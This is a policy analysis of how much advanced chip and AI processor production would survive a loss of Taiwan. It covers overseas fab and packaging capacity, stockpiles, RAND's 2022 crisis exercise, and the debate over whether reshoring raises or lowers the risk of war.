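| United States | Intel, 18A | Up to 40,000 (estimate) | No figure | EMIB in New Mexico |
| United States | Samsung, 2 nm | Trial operations | No figure; 2027 | Not announced |
| South Korea | Samsung, 5 nm and below | Not published | No figure | South Korea |
| Japan | TSMC, 3 nm | None | 6,000, from December 2028 | No published volume |
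| Japan | Rapidus, 2 nm | None | No firm figure; from late 2027 | No published volume |
| Europe | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | Not published | None | Intel's plants elsewhere |
| Taiwan | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm | About 280,000 (estimate) | 2 nm to grow 70% a year until 2028 | CoWoS, 120,000–140,000 (estimate) |

*Taiwan also has large 5 nm lines, which the table leaves out.*

American fabs can start at most about 70,000 leading-edge wafers a month, a quarter of what TSMC can start at 2 nm and 3 nm in Taiwan. South Korea, which had 31 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2022, probably has more advanced capacity than the United States. But Samsung expects its newer lines to be full in 2027, so it would have little to spare for TSMC's customers.

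Grebe (2026) told a House committee in April that Taiwan still has more than 90 percent of advanced capacity. That figure is about right for AI processors but too high for leading-edge capacity as a whole.

The American, Japanese and European programmes all depend on TSMC, which is the sole or majority owner of the new plants in Phoenix, Kumamoto and Dresden. Output is also far below what has been pledged. TSMC has promised $265 billion for Arizona, but its only working fab there makes at most 30,000 wafers a month. Its second Kumamoto plant will open with an eighth of the capacity first planned.

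The programmes differ most in which supply they would preserve if Taiwan were lost. The United States has attracted all three leading-edge makers and most of the new AI chip capacity. Japan is combining a small TSMC plant with a large bet on Rapidus, while Europe has mainly secured production of older chips for cars and machinery. South Korea's fabs are mainly the result of decades of investment by Samsung rather than the recent effort to move production away from Taiwan.

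### AI processors without Taiwan

Without Taiwan, the production step with the least remaining capacity would limit the supply of AI processors. One Arizona wafer holds enough working dies for about 24 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and one CoWoS packaging wafer has room for about 16.

Demand for AI processors exceeds supply, so it is at least as large as present packaging capacity. TrendForce's estimates of that capacity for 2026 add up to about 185,000 wafers a month, roughly 130,000 at TSMC and 55,000 at its partners. At 16 Blackwell-size processors per wafer, that is enough to package about 3 million processors a month worldwide. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year* gives a similar figure for TSMC at the end of 2026 but only 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the start, so average output over the year was lower than the year-end figure.

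Amkor's plant in Peoria, Arizona, is the only one outside Taiwan with both a starting date and a published packaging capacity. NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* gives its expected capacity as about 14,500 wafers a month when complete. That figure comes from the plan the government agreed to fund, which may have changed since.

The next table assumes that a plant runs at half its planned capacity in its first year and at full capacity afterwards. It uses the top of the estimated range for TSMC's first Arizona fab, 30,000 wafers, and assumes that TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto make only AI processors.

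| Capacity outside Taiwan, as a share of present demand | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies, announced schedule | 24% | 65% | 70% |
| CoWoS packaging, announced schedule | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| **Finished processors, announced schedule** | **0%** | **4%** | **8%** |
| Processor dies, two-year delay | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| CoWoS packaging, two-year delay | 0% | 0% | 4% |
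| **Finished processors, two-year delay** | **0%** | **0%** | **4%** |

*Calculated from estimates and company targets. Kumamoto's second plant counts from 2029, or from 2031 with the delay. TSMC's third Arizona fab has no published capacity and is left out.*

Packaging is the limit in every case. At full capacity, Amkor's plant could finish 232,000 Blackwell-size processors a month, using the dies from about 9,700 Arizona wafers. TSMC's first two Arizona fabs should by then make 80,000 wafers a month. More American fabs would not increase the number of finished AI processors without more packaging plants.

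Memory would probably not limit supply if China blockaded only Taiwan, since most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. There are no public figures for how many substrates or testing machines would remain.

The result could be too low for 2026, because some of TSMC's packaging partners have plants in South Korea. No public source gives the number of CoWoS wafers those plants could handle. If they held a fifth of the partners' capacity and could take over Nvidia's designs, the world could finish enough chips to meet about 6 percent of present demand. Intel's EMIB could add more, but only for chips that designers had already adapted to it.

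The largest unknown for 2030 is TSMC's own packaging in Phoenix, because the company has published neither a volume nor a date for it. TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan alone should exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. A plant of that size in Arizona would raise the share of advanced supply that survives in 2030 from 8 percent to about 29 percent.

The result could also be too high, because Amkor may use part of its plant for phone chips or testing. Blackwell's interposers also come from Taiwan, so Amkor could finish Blackwell processors only until its stock of interposers ran out, unless another company learned to make them.

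### Why Taiwan's share may not fall

A country can build many new fabs without raising its share of world capacity, because other countries are building too. TechSpot expects American projects to increase total US capacity across all kinds of chips by about half by 2030, but it expects the US to have only about 10 percent of world output.

The same could happen at the leading edge. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 2 nm capacity should grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. If it starts at 100,000 wafers a month, it would reach about 289,000, nearly all in Taiwan. The increase would be more than twice the planned capacity of the first two Arizona fabs.

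TSMC can also add leading-edge capacity in Taiwan without new buildings. Its 3 nm process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the machines for 5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company is converting some of its 5 nm lines in Tainan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes sugarcane fields in Chiayi county turning into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

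This growth makes it harder for Arizona to reach the 30 percent of TSMC's 2 nm and newer capacity that the company forecasts. If Taiwan could make 289,000 wafers a month, Arizona would need capacity for about 124,000 to reach that share. TSMC's stated goal for the whole Arizona site, including its older 4 nm and 3 nm lines, is at least 100,000, according to a report reposted on SemiWiki. Investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) nevertheless expect a split of 70 to 30 between Taiwan and the United States by 2030. That would require much faster construction, though American build times have already fallen from about three years to between one and a half and two, according to the same article.

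Growing demand similarly lowers the estimate for AI processors. TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027. If buyers take all of it, Amkor's plant, once finished, would cover between 5 and 6 percent of demand instead of 8.

Some progress is possible even if Taiwan's share of advanced chip production stays the same. The number of chips that hospitals, telephone networks and armed forces need grows much more slowly than the AI industry's orders. An extra 50,000 wafers a month in Arizona would therefore protect these users even if Taiwan's output grew faster.

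### What overseas plants need from Taiwan

The count so far assumes that fabs outside Taiwan would run normally during a cutoff, but TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan would have particular trouble doing so because the company manages its production as one system. At its largest sites, TSMC uses central software to keep recipes, machine settings and measurements the same in every fab. Engineers can then apply a yield improvement from one fab to the others, and customers have less retesting to do when production moves. Tom's Hardware expects the third Arizona fab to join this system eventually.

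This arrangement helps Arizona catch up with Taiwan in peacetime, but in a crisis the fab might lose its data connection to Taiwan and the help of the engineers there. It is not publicly known how long the fab could maintain its yield without them. If the number of working Blackwell dies on a wafer fell from 48 to 36, each wafer would supply 18 processors instead of 24.

Each chip design also needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates a lithography machine uses to print it. TSMC makes most of its masks itself, mainly in Taiwan. An overseas fab could keep printing designs it already had masks for, but it would need another mask maker to replace damaged masks or start a new product.

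Spare parts are a further weakness. TSMC's managers once estimated that running a leading-edge fab cost about 50 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan. They attributed perhaps half of the difference to the lack of nearby spare equipment, service firms and experienced workers, according to the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*. More suppliers have since moved to Arizona, but a fab that depends on a part from Hsinchu could still lose a whole production line while it looks for a substitute.

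Over several years, the loss of new processes from TSMC's laboratories in Taiwan would matter most.

Intel and Samsung depend less on Taiwan, although both buy some supplies there. Intel's own server processors probably come closest to being a leading-edge American product made without any major step in Taiwan.

### Stocks and rationing

Stocks of finished chips could give buyers time to adapt, but a national reserve would be difficult to run because American industry uses so many different chips, and a processor designed for one phone is useless in another. An oil reserve avoids this problem because most refineries can use the same few kinds of crude. In 2023 the Hoover Institution recommended studying a limited public reserve. It also suggested that the Pentagon buy several years' supply of the chips in its main weapons, and that companies receive a 25 percent tax credit on chip stocks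 beyond 45 days' use.

A stockpile is worth more when more supply survives, so stockpiles and foreign fabs work best together. A 45-day stockpile lasts 49 days if the company can still buy 8 percent of the chips it normally uses, and about 129 days if it can buy 65 percent.

TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported 87 days of inventory in June, but that would be little help to buyers if Taiwan were lost. The company attributed the recent increase to its new 2 nm production, which is in Taiwan, and inventory held there would be cut off along with the fabs.

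AI companies would at least keep the processors they had already installed. A cutoff would stop them from adding computing power and make failed processors hard to replace, but existing data centres could run for years.

Moving a design to another foundry would take too long to help in the first months. Customers that had already tested their chips in Arizona could increase production there sooner, but only if other customers gave up some of their capacity.

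Governments would then have to decide who got the remaining wafers. The first Arizona fab could use its 30,000 wafers a month to make 18 million phone processors or the dies for 720,000 Blackwells. Choosing Blackwells would make little sense at present, because the dies would pile up for lack of CoWoS packaging. AMD's server processors would be easier to finish elsewhere because, unlike Blackwells and Apple's phone processors, they don't depend on TSMC's packaging methods.

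Weapons production would be the easiest to protect. Most weapons use older chips in small quantities, so a government could put military orders first without taking much from anyone else. Choosing between data centres and consumer products would be harder, because both need leading-edge wafers in very large numbers.

### The RAND exercise

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that the think tank RAND ran in 2022 to test how Americans might handle such a crisis. Players from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips discussed how they would respond to an imagined sequence of events. They worked in three separate teams before comparing their decisions, while RAND's staff controlled the actions of China, Taiwan and other countries.

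In the scenario, which began in 2025, China demanded that Taiwan accept unification, sent ships and aircraft to inspect all cargo, and banned the export of high-end chips to the United States. The researchers tried two versions of what happened next.

In one scenario, Taiwan agreed to unify after a year of debate. China took over the fabs without interrupting production, but skilled workers began to leave the island. U.S. officials wanted to stop sending American designs and know-how to the fabs and considered making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to immigrate. The industry team opposed both ideas. Its members wanted to keep buying from the same fabs and thought hasty action by Washington was the greater danger to their business.

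In the other version, Taiwan refused to unify but tried to avoid a war. It asked the United States not to intervene, and stopped exporting high-end chips to every country so that it would not appear to single out American buyers. China responded by cutting off nearly all of the island's fuel imports, which shut the factories. The three teams now largely agreed, and even the industry players wanted the government to ration the remaining chips.

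The players had to choose between giving in to China and accepting a long depression. Many had not known how much the United States relied on Taiwan, and they first asked for more analysis. Some proposed stockpiling or recycling chips, which Martin and colleagues considered impractical because high-end chips are made for specific products.

The bleak outcome of RAND's exercise came partly from its design. RAND excluded military action, assigned no one to play China or the allies, and did not model the economic effects in detail. The exercise is better evidence of how little the participants knew in 2022 than of how a real crisis would end.

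Several conditions have changed since then. The United States had no leading-edge production at the time. Martin and colleagues cited TSMC's hiring problems in Arizona as a reason to doubt that companies could bring production back, but the first fab there has been in volume production for two years. The US government has also become a large shareholder in Intel. After years of official warnings, chip buyers could less easily claim ignorance of the risk. But the AI boom has increased how much the economy would lose without Taiwan's chips.

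RAND estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough fabs to replace Taiwan's. A single fab can be built in that time, as TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 43 months. But replacing all of TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm capacity would require building more than nine fabs at once, each producing 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC is building or converting about nine fab sections a year, twice its historical pace, but it still has its Taiwanese workforce. Without that workforce, five years would be optimistic for a full replacement.

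Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade of Taiwan to cut output of advanced electronics by 60 percent. Output of AI processors would probably fall much further, because there is little CoWoS packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

### Past forecasts and what companies built

Forecasts have tended to be too optimistic about plants outside Taiwan and too cautious about plants on the island.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
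|---|---|---|
| Samsung will produce chips in Taylor in 2024 | 2021 | Trial operations |
| Intel will produce chips in Ohio in 2025 | 2022 | Due in 2030 or 2031 |
| TSMC will make 4 nm chips in Arizona in 2024 | 2022 | Met |
| TSMC will make 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2026 | 2022 | Due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Europe will make 20% of the world's chips by 2030 | 2021 | About 8% of capacity expected |
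| Taiwan will have 47% of logic capacity below 10 nm in 2032 | 2024 | 62% in 2024, with a different definition of advanced chips |
| TSMC will have 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 | 2024 | About 120,000 to 140,000 |
| The first Arizona fab will reach 30,000 wafers a month by mid-2025 | 2025 | Unconfirmed; estimates run from 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last forecast comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Said to Plan 2nm Production in U.S., 1nm Fab in Tainan* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the fab's capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026, which suggests it was well short of full size in 2025.

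Some recent dates have moved earlier. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027 when demand for AI chips rose. But it also expanded faster in Taiwan to meet that demand, so the foreign share changed less than one might expect from the new date.

The Commerce Department's main target is for 2030, when it expects the United States to make 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic, up from nothing in 2022, according to GAO. TSMC's first two Arizona fabs and Intel's Fab 52 should together be able to start about 120,000 wafers a month. If TSMC's 2 nm capacity grows as planned until 2028 and its 3 nm capacity stays the same, those two processes will account for about 469,000 wafers a month. The American fabs would then have 20 percent of the combined total, before counting Taiwan's 5 nm lines, South Korea or any growth after 2028. To reach the target, the United States will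 also need large volumes from Samsung's Taylor plant and TSMC's third Arizona fab by 2030.

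## Does moving production make a conflict more or less likely?

Moving chip production out of Taiwan will probably have little effect on the risk of war this decade, because so little of it will have moved by 2030. In the longer term, it could raise or lower the risk, depending on how much chips matter to China in deciding whether to attack and to the United States in deciding whether to defend the island.

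### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than its lead in advanced chipmaking. The phrase "silicon shield" comes from *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), a newspaper article by the technology journalist Craig Addison, who soon expanded it into a book. Taiwan was then the third-largest maker of information technology hardware, and Addison's argument covered computers and networking equipment as well as chips.

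In the first form of the theory, China refrains from attacking because its own economy needs Taiwan's factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that China's reliance on the company deters war, the Taipei Times reported. He said an invasion would leave TSMC's fabs unable to operate and cause economic turmoil on both sides.

In the second form, the United States defends Taiwan because the American economy needs the chips. Addison thought this need made American military action "highly probable". He compared it with the 1991 Gulf War, which he believed was fought more to protect oil supplies than to protect Kuwait. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, updated the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, writing that the United States needs Taiwan to win its AI contest with China. The State Department responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming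 TSMC's investment in Arizona, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

If China learns to make its own advanced chips, it will have less to lose from attacking Taiwan, which weakens the first form. New fabs in Arizona weaken the second form by reducing America's need for Taiwan. They do not weaken the first, because the United States would be unlikely to sell their output to China during a war.

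### Export controls and China's cost of war

Some critics of American export controls argue that the controls reduce what China would lose in a war, because it already does without the restricted chips. The usual reply is that China still buys many other Taiwanese chips.

The trade figures support the reply. If Chinese companies had kept their 2019 share of TSMC's revenue, they would have bought about $18 billion of chips from it in 2024 instead of $10 billion. The $8 billion difference is less than a tenth of the nearly $90 billion of Taiwanese chips that China imports each year. This comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, because AI processors matter more to China's government than their price suggests. Many of the imported chips also go into products for foreign brands, so foreign companies would share the loss if those imports stopped.

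Bloomberg Economics cut its estimate of China's loss in a war by about a third between 2024 and 2026. Lower dependence on Taiwanese chips is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should also have reduced the estimated loss from a blockade, which did not change.

The export controls may have a larger effect on which country would lose more from a war. A war that destroyed TSMC's fabs would cut American AI companies off from nearly all new processors, while Huawei could still get some from SMIC. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its position relative to the United States might see an advantage in that, even though its own economy would shrink. This is conjecture about motives and can't be tested with trade figures.

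Research on trade and war gives only limited support to the first form of the theory. John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied 1950 to 1985 and found that countries that traded more with each other had fewer military disputes, but Katherine Barbieri studied 1870 to 1938 and found that close economic ties made disputes more likely. Dale Copeland argues that expectations matter more than current trade. He cites Japan, which went to war in 1941 after an American oil embargo led it to expect that it would grow weaker. If Copeland is right, China's present imports will do little to deter it once its leaders expect to lose access to Taiwanese chips anyway. In that case, further controls could add to the risk even if they affected little trade.

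### Does Beijing take chips into account?

China's stated reasons for using force are political. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and neither condition concerns trade. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, quotes a 2013 Chinese military text that calls Taiwan a "core interest" with no "room to maneuver".

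But a government with political aims can still consider what it would lose in a war. McKinney and Harris point out that China has tolerated the present situation for decades and that a war would endanger its other goals, such as modernising its economy by 2035. In 1975 Mao Zedong told the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, that Taiwan might return in a hundred years.

It is harder to tell whether chips are a large enough part of what China would lose to affect its decision. The Hoover Institution's working group concluded that they are not a major factor for Beijing. Focus Taiwan's *'Silicon shield' can't help Taiwan deter China* (2023) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also dismissed the idea that chips deter China.

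Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, gives the fullest argument for this view. It argues that if losing chips could deter China, its leaders would probably wait to attack until the country could make its own. If they were willing to accept the far greater harm of a war with the United States, a chip shortage would not stop them. But losing chips would add to that harm, so it could still affect a close decision. A delay would also benefit Taiwan, since SMIC is unlikely to match TSMC for many years.

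The fabs are a poor reason to invade Taiwan, because captured fabs would still need machines, parts and chemicals from the United States and its allies. A sudden shutdown could also damage equipment that would take months or years to repair or replace, according to a US congressional commission that Defense Priorities quotes. Even so, one Chinese economist urged China in 2022 to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

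Anyone can read Chinese laws and military texts on Taiwan, but how China's leaders would weigh chips in private is a matter of judgement.

### How new fabs could change American policy

Each of the main arguments about reshoring depends on a different premise:

| Argument | Effect on the risk of war | Main premise | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan | Higher | Washington would fight partly to keep its chips | Officials' statements, but not a future president's decision |
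| China will find it harder to blackmail the United States | Lower | Fear of a chip shortage would hold Washington back | How much supply would survive |
| Investment will tie the two countries together | Lower | Business ties lead to military support | The investment, but not the support |
| Moving production will hardly matter | None | Both governments decide on other grounds | Laws and past crises, but not private reasoning |

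Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the blackmail argument in September 2025, when he proposed that Taiwan split its chip production evenly with the United States. "If you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" he asked, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. He meant that the United States could not protect Taiwan without a secure supply of chips at home. The South China Morning Post took him to mean that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless the island moved a significant share of production to America. Lutnick was bargaining over tariffs at the time, so his remarks are weak evidence of what a president would do in a war.

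Martin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from RAND's exercise. They argue that whichever side can better withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage. That advantage could be a powerful deterrent if the United States and its allies held it, but China could use it to act with less fear that they would interfere.

The blackmail argument and the argument about a weaker reason to fight both assume that chips matter to Washington, but they predict opposite effects. Which is right depends partly on whether fighting would save the chip supply. In an invasion it probably would not, because the fabs would likely stop working no matter who won. In a blockade the fabs might be intact, in which case the United States could restore supply by breaking it. If Taiwan gave in to Chinese pressure without a war, American companies might keep getting chips only if Washington did nothing,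 which is what the industry players in RAND's exercise wanted it to do.

Dependence on Taiwan therefore gives the United States a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to join one that has already damaged the fabs. This suggests reshoring would reduce Taiwan's protection less than the silicon shield theory implies, except in a blockade.

Supporters of closer ties expect investment to increase American interest in Taiwan. The Stimson Center argues that joint work on AI could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield even as some production moves. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that fabs abroad turn TSMC from a single point of failure into a trusted partner. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears this increased interest, warning that TSMC's money may come to look like "a large bribe" and could help draw the United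 States into a war with China.

Business ties might affect American policy less than either side expects. If China took Taiwan, the United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fabs. American companies would lose access to new processes from TSMC's Taiwanese laboratories, but they might lose it even if the United States fought.

The Hoover Institution's group thinks the United States should defend Taiwan for the sake of shared values and regional security. It says the programmes should reduce dependence until access to Taiwanese chips is no longer a significant factor in an American decision to intervene. The group argues that spreading production to more countries makes foreign support "less transactional" and improves deterrence.

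The United States has intervened around Taiwan without a chip motive. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, when China fired missiles near the island. Chips could still have given the United States another reason to act, so an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) goes too far when it cites the long history of American interest in Taiwan to call the silicon shield a myth.

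President Trump's remarks suggest that dependence on Taiwan's chips does not guarantee American support for the island. He had $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026). Trump said the last thing the United States needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away". At the time, American AI companies relied on Taiwan for nearly all their processors. But American presidents have long avoided saying whether they would defend Taiwan, so his caution does not show that he would refuse.

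Opinion surveys provide only indirect evidence. In 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 52 percent of Americans favoured sending troops if China invaded Taiwan, the first majority since it began asking in 1982. The survey does not show how many of them had chips in mind. In Taiwan, the share of people who considered the United States trustworthy fell from 45 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023, according to surveys by Academia Sinica, the national research academy. This decline came before the Trump administration's push to move chip production, so it must have had other causes.

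### The "broken nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris proposed a different way to use the fabs to deter China. They doubted that the United States could still stop an invasion by force, and wanted to make Taiwan not worth conquering.

McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Losing the fabs would halt China's high-tech industries during the war and damage its economy for years. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge. As a precedent, they cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines to deter a German attack.

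Under the full plan, Taiwan could also announce that it would fire missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai, and the United States could lead an embargo on chip sales to China. Washington would assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris accept that no single punishment would be enough.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said destroying it was unnecessary because the company could not keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, mentioned a proposal to threaten to blow up the fabs. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

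The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips to make missiles. It recommends a chip embargo instead. The point about missiles is probably overstated, because Taiwan could stockpile the older chips that most weapons use.

A more serious problem is that Taiwan's leaders might not carry out the threat to destroy the fabs. Once Chinese troops had landed, doing so would ruin the island's main industry and might do nothing to stop the invasion. An automatic trigger would prevent the leaders from hesitating, but it could go off by mistake. The threat also adds little deterrence if China already expects a war to shut down the fabs. New fabs abroad would make it easier for the United States to support such a plan, because it would lose less if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed,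 but they would not reduce the damage to Taiwan.

### Disabling the machines remotely

ASML may be able to stop TSMC's most advanced production by remotely disabling the EUV machines it made for TSMC's plants in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by the Bangkok Post, that ASML had told the Dutch government it could do this, and that the Netherlands had simulated a possible invasion of Taiwan. The article cited unnamed people, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

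Even if the remote shut-off failed, the machines would quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts because they need such frequent maintenance, Bloomberg's sources said. This claim is easier to believe than the shut-off claim because it fits what engineers know about EUV machines and does not depend on a secret capability.

The reported remote shut-off covers only EUV machines, so it would not directly stop fabs that make older chips with other equipment. It has a clear advantage over explosives because engineers could presumably restart the machines if the invasion failed. Either method makes the fabs less useful to an invader, but neither would deter a government that wanted the island for political reasons and did not expect to get working fabs.

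### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

A small increase in the risk of war could cancel the benefit of moving production. On the companies' announced schedule, plants outside Taiwan could finish enough AI processors in 2030 to meet about 8 percent of present demand. If losing chips accounts for half the cost of a war, roughly the ratio of Bloomberg Economics' blockade and war estimates, and the chip loss falls in proportion to the AI processors that survive, those plants would reduce the cost of a war by about 4 percent. A relative increase of about 4 percent in the probability of war, for example from 10 percent to 10.4 percent, would cancel that benefit.

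Saving 8 percent of the processors would then reduce the total cost of a war by 4 percent. If the chance of war were 10 percent, an increase to 10.4 percent would cancel the benefit. If TSMC also opened a large packaging plant in Arizona, 29 percent of the supply might survive, and the chance of war would have to rise to about 11.7 percent to cancel the benefit.

No one can measure changes this small. If moving production makes American threats more credible, the chance of war will fall and the benefit will be larger than calculated. The new plants would also protect buyers from earthquakes and droughts in Taiwan, regardless of how China or the United States reacts to the move.
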